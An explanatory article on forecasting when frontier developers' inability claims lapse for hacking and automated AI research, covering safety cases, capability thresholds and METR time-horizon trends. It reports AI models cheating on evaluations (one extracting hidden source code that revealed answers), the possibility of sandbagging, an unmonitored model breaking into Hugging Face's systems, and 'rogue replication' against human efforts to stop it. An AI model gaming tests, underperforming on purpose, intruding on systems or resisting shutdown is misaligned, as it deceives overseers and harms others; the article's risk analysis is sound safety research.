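# Forecasts of when inability claims lapse for cyber offense and automated AI research

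## What an inability claim says and when it lapses

An inability claim is the claim that an AI model lacks the capability needed to cause a given harm, whatever safeguards surround it. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, long relied on it as their main argument for safety, because if a model cannot break into a hospital's network, it matters little whether someone tricks it into trying. The argument weakens as models improve, and eventually the claim lapses, meaning that the developer can no longer support it. Researchers have tried to forecast lapses in two domains, offensive hacking and the automation of AI research, mostly by extending trends in models' test results. By November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had given up the claim in both domains at one or more of the capability levels in its safety policy, so some of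 the forecasts can now be checked against events.

### Inability as one argument among several

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. The practice comes from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the debate over applying it to AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk", so someone must decide beforehand how much risk to accept.

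*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make in a safety case into four categories. In an inability argument, the developer claims that its AI systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the developer accepts that they might, but claims that the measures around them prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the systems could do substantial harm, but claims that they behave well anyway. In a deference argument, the developer relies on credible AI advisors who assert that the systems are safe. The paper arranges the categories by how powerful the AI is. The more powerful the system, the further a developer has to move from inability arguments towards the others.

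An inability argument is easier to support than the arguments that replace it, because it needs little beyond tests of the model. It does not depend on filters holding up against determined users, or on anyone understanding what the model is disposed to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), its policy for handling severe risks, made this argument openly. It said that the limitations of OpenAI's models had until then given the company confidence in releasing them, and that even without safeguards the models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The framework defines "severe" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

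An inability claim concerns a particular harm, usually at a particular level. A developer may no longer be able to claim that a model cannot help a beginner hack a poorly defended business, but still be able to claim that it cannot attack a power grid unaided. Inability claims about hacking can therefore lapse on different dates.

### From a broad claim to a test score

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out what a full inability argument for hacking would look like. They came mainly from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They wrote the template for developers deciding whether to release a model, and presented it as a proof of concept that does not guarantee safety.

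The argument starts with a claim too broad to test and works down to claims that a test can settle. At some steps the developer splits a claim into parts that together cover it, and at others the developer replaces a claim about the world with one about something similar that can be measured. Each step adds an assumption that may be false, either that the parts are complete or that the substitute resembles the original. Goemans and colleagues call a specific way for the argument to fail a defeater, and they attach defeaters to most of the links between claims.

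The top-level claim of the cyber argument is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The group did not put a number on "unacceptable" because they judged that nobody could yet evaluate a numerical risk threshold reliably. They then divided attacks into conventional ones, which resemble attacks seen before, and novel ones. Evaluators can list conventional attacks and test for them. Because they cannot test for an attack that nobody has imagined, the developer must instead promise to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when something new turns up, and take the model offline in an emergency. The argument about novel attacks therefore relies almost entirely on the developer's response rather than on the model's inability. It faces two defeaters. The first is that harm may arrive faster than the monitoring can catch it, especially once a developer has published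 a model's weights for anyone to copy. The second is that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

The conventional branch continues with risk models, each of which combines a type of attacker, a means of harm and a target. Goemans and colleagues work through the example of a technical non-expert who uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the AI model gives this person no significant uplift, meaning improvement in performance from using it. More exactly, it must not raise the non-expert to the level of the next type of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Developers need only examine the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model too weak to enable a basic attack is unlikely to enable a sophisticated one. One defeater is that governments keep some attack methods secret,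 so a developer's list of risk models may omit an easy route that only intelligence agencies know about.

Evaluators cannot test a model by having beginners attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, which stand in for steps of the real activity. The template has one set for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them, both consisting of capture-the-flag tasks, in which a player recovers a hidden string from a vulnerable system. A discovery task might require the model to identify which file contains a flaw, and then which lines. Evaluators set the pass mark by measuring how well people do on the tasks. Suppose that non-experts with a search engine solve 10 percent of the tasks and apprentices solve 40 percent (the numbers are invented). The inability claim would still hold if a non-expert solved 15 percent with the model's help, but not if they solved 45 percent.

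This link can fail in many ways. Evaluators under pressure to release a model may pick tasks it does badly on. Adding up scores may hide how separate skills combine in a real attack. Volunteers in an experiment don't have the motives and constraints of criminals, so the human baselines are doubtful too. Goemans and colleagues considered the shortage of good data on human uplift a weakness of the whole approach.

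Next the developer chooses evaluation settings. People can attempt the tasks with the model as a chat assistant, or the model can attempt them alone as an agent, with or without hints from an evaluator. Testing only chat users would miss a route to harm, because a skilled attacker could build an agent around the model that achieves more than the attacker would by chatting with it.

The results come last, and a low score supports the claim only if the evaluators brought out everything the model could do. Trying to do so, through prompts, tools, extra training and a generous budget, is called elicitation. For the more dangerous attackers, the template requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means evaluators keep refining prompts, supporting software and fine-tuning (further training on specific data) until the gains tail off and the model no longer fails for trivial reasons. Even then,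 defeaters remain. Other people may know better techniques that they haven't shared. A state may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. They proposed fine-tuning as a check, but noted that it can also fail to uncover a hidden ability.

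A common remedy for weak elicitation is to set the threshold low enough that a model scoring below it would still be harmless after a moderate jump in performance following release. OpenAI goes further in its framework, treating any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. One clean success is therefore enough to show that a capability exists, but even many failures don't show that the model lacks it.

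### How the claim is lost

An inability claim lapses most clearly when the model demonstrates the capability, either in a test realistic enough to leave little doubt or in an actual attack.

A claim can also lapse when nobody has seen the model do the harmful thing, but its results are so close to the threshold, or experts are so uneasy, that the developer can no longer rule the capability out. This is enough because the burden of proof lies with the developer. It also makes the date partly a matter of judgement. Goemans and colleagues conceded that their template treats claims as either true or false, when real developers hold them with varying confidence. OpenAI's procedure allows for this. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", but the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of its leaders, weighs all the evidence before it recommends a finding. Two committees with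 identical scores could reasonably date the lapse several months apart.

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it can no longer show inability or separate stronger models from weaker ones. In the template, a model's failure on the proxy tasks is the evidence that it would fail in the world. Once the model passes those tasks, the developer loses that evidence, and the inability claim has no support unless someone builds a harder test. The claim may still be true. Passing the proxy tasks does not show that a model can attack a real power grid, because the tasks are usually easier than the real thing.

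OpenAI's record on hacking shows how far apart these events can be. GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The test was not yet saturated, though another three months of gains at that rate would have saturated it. By December the company was planning as though each new model might reach the lower of its two cyber thresholds. Models took much longer to reach the upper one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met the upper threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that it did.

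The comparison mixes two thresholds. The first is reached when hacking tests stop reassuring anyone, and the second when a model attacks hardened systems on its own. A capture-the-flag score was never strong evidence about the second. Still, two forecasters asked in 2025, one about each threshold, could both have been right with answers most of a year apart. Forecasts in this field often leave unclear which threshold they are about.

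### Where the developers drew the lines

A capability threshold is a level of capability, defined in a developer's safety framework, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. OpenAI's framework defines two in each risk domain, High and Critical. High marks a significant increase in an existing route to severe harm, and a model that reaches it needs adequate safeguards before release. Critical marks a qualitatively new threat, and safeguards must then be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't intend to release the model. OpenAI must also halt further development at Critical until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

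The definitions below come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. OpenAI restated the Critical cyber definition in nearly the same words when it assessed Astra in August 2026. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal requirements such as the EU's AI Act and leaves the older framework in use. In the table, a zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers.

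| Domain and level | What the model must be able to do | Help to people, or autonomous work? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, whether by automating them from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Mostly autonomous work, which lets human attackers do more of what they already do |
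| Cybersecurity, Critical | With tools, find zero-days and build working exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems with no human involved; or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | Autonomous work |
| AI self-improvement, High | Have the same impact as giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Help to the company's own researchers |
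| AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research. The sign is either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generational improvement in models in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Autonomous work on the first sign; the second measures only the speed of progress |

None of the four matches the risk model that Goemans and colleagues worked through with their template, in which a beginner gains a skill. Such uplift is central to OpenAI's High threshold for biology. In cyber, both levels depend largely on what the model does by itself, so a trial of novices with a chat assistant provides rather little evidence about either. The thresholds also depend heavily on words such as "many", "hardened" and "reasonably", which the framework does not quantify.

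The thresholds for AI self-improvement (OpenAI's name for the automation of AI research) pose a different problem. The definition requires generational improvements, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for "several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as the accelerated pace, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means three, a developer waiting for this sign would see about three generations of models before the definition was met. OpenAI itself calls it a lagging indicator. It can confirm that the threshold was crossed, but it gives almost no useful warning.

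Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began with a similar policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version set the protections required at each level of capability, and the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and periodic risk reports.

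*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for AI research as AI-assisted work that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, whether the doubling comes from faster human researchers or from models working alone. Doubling looks like a lower threshold than the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical definition, although the overall pace of capabilities and the time between two model generations are not quite the same quantity. A company can evidently give up an inability claim before it has a model that refutes it. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 based on the models it expected to build, a day after stating in the system card for its newest model (a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) that this model did not meet it.

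In 2025, Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking and treated cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating. The threshold changes listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concern AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber uplift level when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. For machine-learning research, the framework has one level for a model that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and another for a model that can take over the work of whole research teams. The company also sets alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review the response plan, according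 to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of developers' policies.

### Why a date is worth having

Safeguards take months to build, so a developer can't rely on testing each new model and responding to whatever it finds. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's protections. The method had to match everything that outside participants in its bug bounty had found against its filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this one component of one safeguard on 6 October, nearly three months ahead of target and seven and a half months after setting the goal.

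OpenAI paused some of its work when the capability arrived before the safeguards were ready. After an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after the early results on Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that a significant number of Astra workloads were still stopped until engineers could move them to more secure environments, and that the new monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. On 30 November, Anthropic also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to develop protections. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest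 frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, left open a longer delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Release is also the wrong deadline to plan for, because companies use models internally first. In August 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model, more capable than any it sold, that its staff already used heavily to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Automated AI research happens inside the company, so a safety case that begins at release begins after the risk does. Goemans and colleagues' template covers deployment decisions, but they expected stronger systems to need safety cases at other points, such as the decision to continue training. OpenAI adopted this view in September 2026. In *Towards safety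 cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

The Hugging Face breach shows how a bad forecast can leave a model without safeguards. OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In effect, OpenAI had relied on an inability claim that it had not tested well enough.

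OpenAI's framework already gives forecasts a formal role. It applies extra caution to models that have reached Critical or are "forecasted to reach" it, and it commits the company to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It announced the revision on 18 August 2026, eleven days after conceding that Astra might already have reached that level.

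## How a trend in task length is turned into a date

Most attempts to date a lapse start from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed describing each model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued for five more years and the results carried over to real software work, AI systems could automate many tasks that take a person a month. A forecaster can extend the trend to whatever task length seems dangerous and read off the date.

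### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. It contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

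METR then has the model attempt the same tasks as an agent, using software that gives it tools and lets it work step by step. After adjusting this setup on a small practice set, METR runs the model six times on each task, with a time limit and a token budget (a cap on the text the model may produce). Reviewers look for runs where the model cheated and mark those as failures.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

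P = σ(α − β log₂ t)

Here t is the time a human needs, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and at a given β, a more capable model has a higher α. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the expression in brackets equals zero, so H50 = 2^(α/β). For 80 percent success, the expression must equal ln 4, about 1.39, so H80 = H50 × 2^(−1.39/β).

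For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 30 minutes. These imply a β of roughly 0.57. The curve then predicts success on about 36 percent of tasks twice as long as the 50 percent horizon and 24 percent of tasks four times as long.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work unattended, and agents usually finish several times faster than a human would. A 50 percent horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

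METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates. The slope gives the time the horizon takes to double, which depends a good deal on where the line starts. After METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the doubling time was still about 196 days for the line starting in 2019, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024.

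### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon today is H₀ and doubles every D days, after t days it is H₀ × 2^(t/D). The forecaster chooses H*, the horizon taken to mark the capability threshold, and solves for the day on which the trend reaches it:

lapse date = today + D × log₂(H*/H₀) − lead time

The lead time accounts for the time a developer uses a model internally before outsiders can measure it. Working out when to start building safeguards also requires subtracting the months they take to build.

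The table applies the formula, with no lead time, to Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released the model in late November 2025, and METR estimated its 50 percent horizon at 320 minutes. The 40-hour working week and 167-hour working month come from *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of the software business that projects METR's trend in the same way.

| H* | D = 196 days (trend since 2019) | D = 131 days (since 2023) | D = 89 days (since 2024) |
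|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | June 2027 | December 2026 | August 2026 |
| 80 hours | December 2027 | April 2027 | November 2026 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | July 2028 | September 2027 | February 2027 |

Doubling H* moves the date by exactly one doubling time, so on the fastest trend a forecaster who misjudges the danger threshold by a factor of two gets the date wrong by only three months. An error in D matters more because it scales the whole interval. The slowest trend takes 2.2 times as long as the fastest to reach any target, a difference of ten months for the working week and about 17 months for the working month.

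The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a span of about two doublings, or nine months at the 131-day rate. The date ranges in *The Customer Is the Builder* omit this uncertainty because they come from refitting the line to 10,000 resampled sets of models, which captures variation between models but not uncertainty about METR's tasks.

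### METR's 2025 forecasts for OpenAI

In 2025 METR used time horizons to argue that two OpenAI models, and the models likely to follow them, stayed below a level of concern. This extended an inability argument to systems that did not yet exist. METR considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires resources and keeps itself running despite human efforts to stop it. Because either could happen before a model's release, METR focused on what further development might produce.

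In the first report, in August, METR found that neither danger was likely from GPT-5 or from further incremental development. It supported the horizon estimate with OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assurances and with an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review found many instances of cheating but helped to establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR later acknowledged a flaw in the forecast. It had defined "incremental" as a gain no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, so the finding covered future models only if they were not much better, and it did not indicate how long that would last.

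In November, METR switched to a fixed period of six months for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's horizon was only a little longer than GPT-5's and fell between the predictions of the seven-month trend and a more recent four-month one. METR then resampled its data repeatedly, each time estimating both a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a starting horizon. It moved the starting point back 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results for each future date. This gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable ways of doing the calculation would give a horizon below 20 hours.

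METR gave several reasons for treating a 50 percent time horizon of 20 hours as safe. A model at that level would fail more than half the time on longer tasks, and METR expected its 80 percent horizon to be about a quarter as long. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of it had together made five attempts at each of two tasks that METR judged would take a programmer more than 20 hours, and every attempt failed. METR also thought that, in at least some areas, checking an agent's code takes more than a tenth of the time a programmer would need to write it, which would keep the speed-up there below tenfold however fast the agent works. Agents had generally done better on benchmarks than in messier settings, and METR's productivity trial had found little or no benefit from AI even on short tasks.

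METR needed only a value safely below H*, which is much easier to defend than an estimate of H* itself. The argument assumed no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power, and it relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified. METR had also been making forward projections for only about eight months.

### What METR measured in 2026

In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, close to the 13-hour bound in METR's worst case. That bound applied to OpenAI, however, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 5.9 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, well below it. METR had also revised its measurements in January, after setting the bound, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and Opus 4.5's by 11 percent. Adjusting the bound by these percentages gives a range of 15 to 21 hours. The industry's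 progress therefore stayed within METR's worst case for the first months, but came much closer to it than it should to a 97.5th percentile.

In January 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra made a central forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In March, she withdrew that forecast as much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She now guessed that the best horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

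By then METR was running out of tasks. In November 2025 it had estimated the highest score its suite could give by scoring a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. That agent scored only about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours with some faulty tasks removed. METR's worst case for April 2026 was therefore near the limit of what its suite could measure. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert puts at 16 hours or more, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

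METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had run in its standard agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Counting such runs as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. The same choice had moved GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. Sol's lowest and highest estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, which shifts any forecast date by about 20 months at one doubling every 131 days.

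METR still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may be a sensible judgement about one model, but because it relied partly on the trend, it isn't evidence that the trend had held.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest estimates, which use a new set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In the first row of the table, the two faster trends reach a working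 week in August and December 2026, so both were fairly accurate. The trend since 2019 gives June 2027, which is at least seven months too late. Cotra's original median was too low, and 100 hours now looks too high, although the comparison is rough because the tasks are different.

### Disputes over the line

The most damaging objection is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. They come with clear instructions, and a program usually scores the result. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so developers may have been improving their models fastest on the kind of task METR measures. METR accepts much of this. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole work instead of running automatic checks. METR also says that its horizons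 reflect how long a task would take a new hire or freelancer without background knowledge, not someone familiar with the project. But it replies that other domains show similar exponential growth from different starting levels.

If so, the objection would delay the date without changing the doubling time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) provides figures for roughly estimating that delay. Naam compared task horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with METR horizons inferred from the same models' scores on a broader capability index. At 80 percent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times longer than those at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. That is a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half at 3.6 months each. Naam also found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than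 the extrapolation. A growing gap would mean that horizons on real work have a longer doubling time, so adding a fixed delay would not correct the dates. However, four months is a short period to support that conclusion, and the METR horizons in the comparison were inferred, not measured.

METR's own November results also show a gap. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Two ratings are too few to establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.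 This difficulty matters more for forecasts about AI research, which requires choosing what to work on, than for forecasts about finding and exploiting software flaws, where an attempt either works or doesn't.

Other critics object that too few long tasks support the estimates. *How to game the METR plot* cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved almost 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours but received a 50 percent horizon of only 59 minutes. It had solved no tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve. METR's January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the estimates, and the top of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

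METR (2026) estimates the size of these errors. The choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which makes the forecast date uncertain by one doubling time either way. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. A forecast based on 50 percent success would then be later by up to 0.6 of a doubling time, and one based on 80 percent success would be earlier by up to a full doubling time.

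The human times have biases that pull in opposite directions. METR thinks it overestimates how long experts need, because its contractors lack the context that a professional has on the job. But it also averages only successful attempts, which biases the times downward. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. It also found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time, D, never changed by more than 10 percent. This suggests that D is robust to errors in the human times, though stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for that bias. If the forecaster measures H* and H₀ on the same scale, an error that multiplies both by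 the same factor cancels out of the formula. It does not cancel when H* comes from another source, such as an estimate of how long a real research project takes.

The trend may also not be exponential. METR replies that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has not slowed, and without a slowdown, small changes in the data can move the estimated plateau almost anywhere. Growth faster than exponential is harder to dismiss, since AI that helps to build better AI could keep shortening the doubling time. If, for illustration, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, five doublings would take as long as 4.1 at the original rate, which would hardly change a near-term forecast. But infinitely many doublings would take only as long as ten at the original rate, so distant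 thresholds would be reached at almost the same time.

Some evidence suggests acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI contributed to the research. The horizons don't show this acceleration so far. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024, though the tasks differ.

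*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the earlier speed. It refits the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI system rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and was close to proportional elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range between GPT-4, which had a time horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of an hour. A doubling time fitted to those years could be too short for later ones, but progress has not slowed much, if at all, with the models of 2026.

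### Choosing the threshold

Even a perfectly known trend gives no date until the forecaster chooses a threshold horizon, H*, and there is no agreed way to choose it. OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do or how much it speeds up research, not in hours. The forecaster must also decide how reliable the model has to be. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80 percent horizon was less than a fifth as long as its 50 percent horizon, so requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 puts the date about 2.4 doublings later. A dangerous use might need 99 percent success. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

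Cotra doubts that task length means much as a measure of difficulty beyond a few weeks of work. A person debugging a program for an hour can't usefully divide the job among colleagues, but a project that takes a year nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If every larger project could be fully divided, AI agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could keep any of them moving by sharing the pieces among themselves. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Her colleague has suggested instead measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need.

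Someone who accepts the strong version of this argument might set H* at 80 hours for automated AI research, while someone who rejects it might set it at 2,000 hours, a working year. The two values are 4.6 doublings apart, which is nearly 17 months at the pace reported in November 2026 and two and a half years at the pace of the original trend.

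## Time-horizon trends in offensive cyber tasks

METR measured time horizons mostly on software engineering tasks, but attackers need more than programming skill. Three studies have therefore applied the same method to hacking tasks. They found doubling times ranging from 4.7 to 9.8 months, a difference that changes the formula's forecast dates by years.

### From a hobby project to a professional study

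For *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (July 2025), Sean Peters, a software engineer who paid for the tests privately, gathered 552 tasks from five benchmarks. In 362 of them, the goal was to write a short terminal command, which takes a person between a second and four minutes. Peters wrote 200 of these because older models can only solve very easy tasks. The other 190 were capture-the-flag tasks: 100 beginners' exercises of up to ten minutes from InterCode-CTF, 50 university competition problems of up to six hours from NYU CTF, and 40 problems of up to 25 hours from CyBench, which draws on competitions around the world. One CyBench task involves working out how a key-storage service checks whether it has seen a key before, then using a published pair of colliding inputs to gain administrator access. The first team to solve it took about seven and a half hours.

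Only CyBench came with real human times, called "first blood" times, which measure how long the first team to solve each problem took. Peters timed some of the shortest commands by hand and estimated the rest. For the other three benchmarks, Peters estimated times with help from an AI model, relying on it more as the tasks got longer and more complex. Each tested model had one attempt per task. On the capture-the-flag tasks, it could make at most 15 tool calls (commands or other actions in its test environment) for InterCode and 25 for the harder sets.

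Across seven leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months. The best models reached a horizon of six minutes, a tenth of what METR had found for software. Peters suspected that the human times explained part of this gap, because elite competition teams work much faster than METR's contractors, which makes the same task look shorter. Hacking may also be harder for models, since one wrong step can ruin an exploit and leave few clues about why.

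Peters projected that the horizon would reach a full week in a little over five years, but a five-month doubling time implies an earlier date. Going from six minutes to a 40-hour week takes 8.6 doublings, or 43 months, which puts the date around the start of 2029. METR's seven-month doubling time would give roughly five years.

In November 2025, Peters listed the study's main weaknesses: only one attempt per task, human times that depended on AI estimates, and long tasks that all came from competitions. Jack Payne was to lead an extension with several attempts per task, time estimates from a paid security professional, and tasks from CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use real vulnerabilities in real software. Peters says in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that this work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, a non-profit in Australia. The Lyptus study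 is therefore an improved version of the first study, not an independent check on it.

Lyptus published its results in 2026. *Import AI 452* (Clark 2026) describes 291 tasks, with human completion times that ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate, and lists seven benchmarks, the five Peters used and two more. Models could use two million tokens per task, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus found that time horizons doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The two newest frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 50 percent horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

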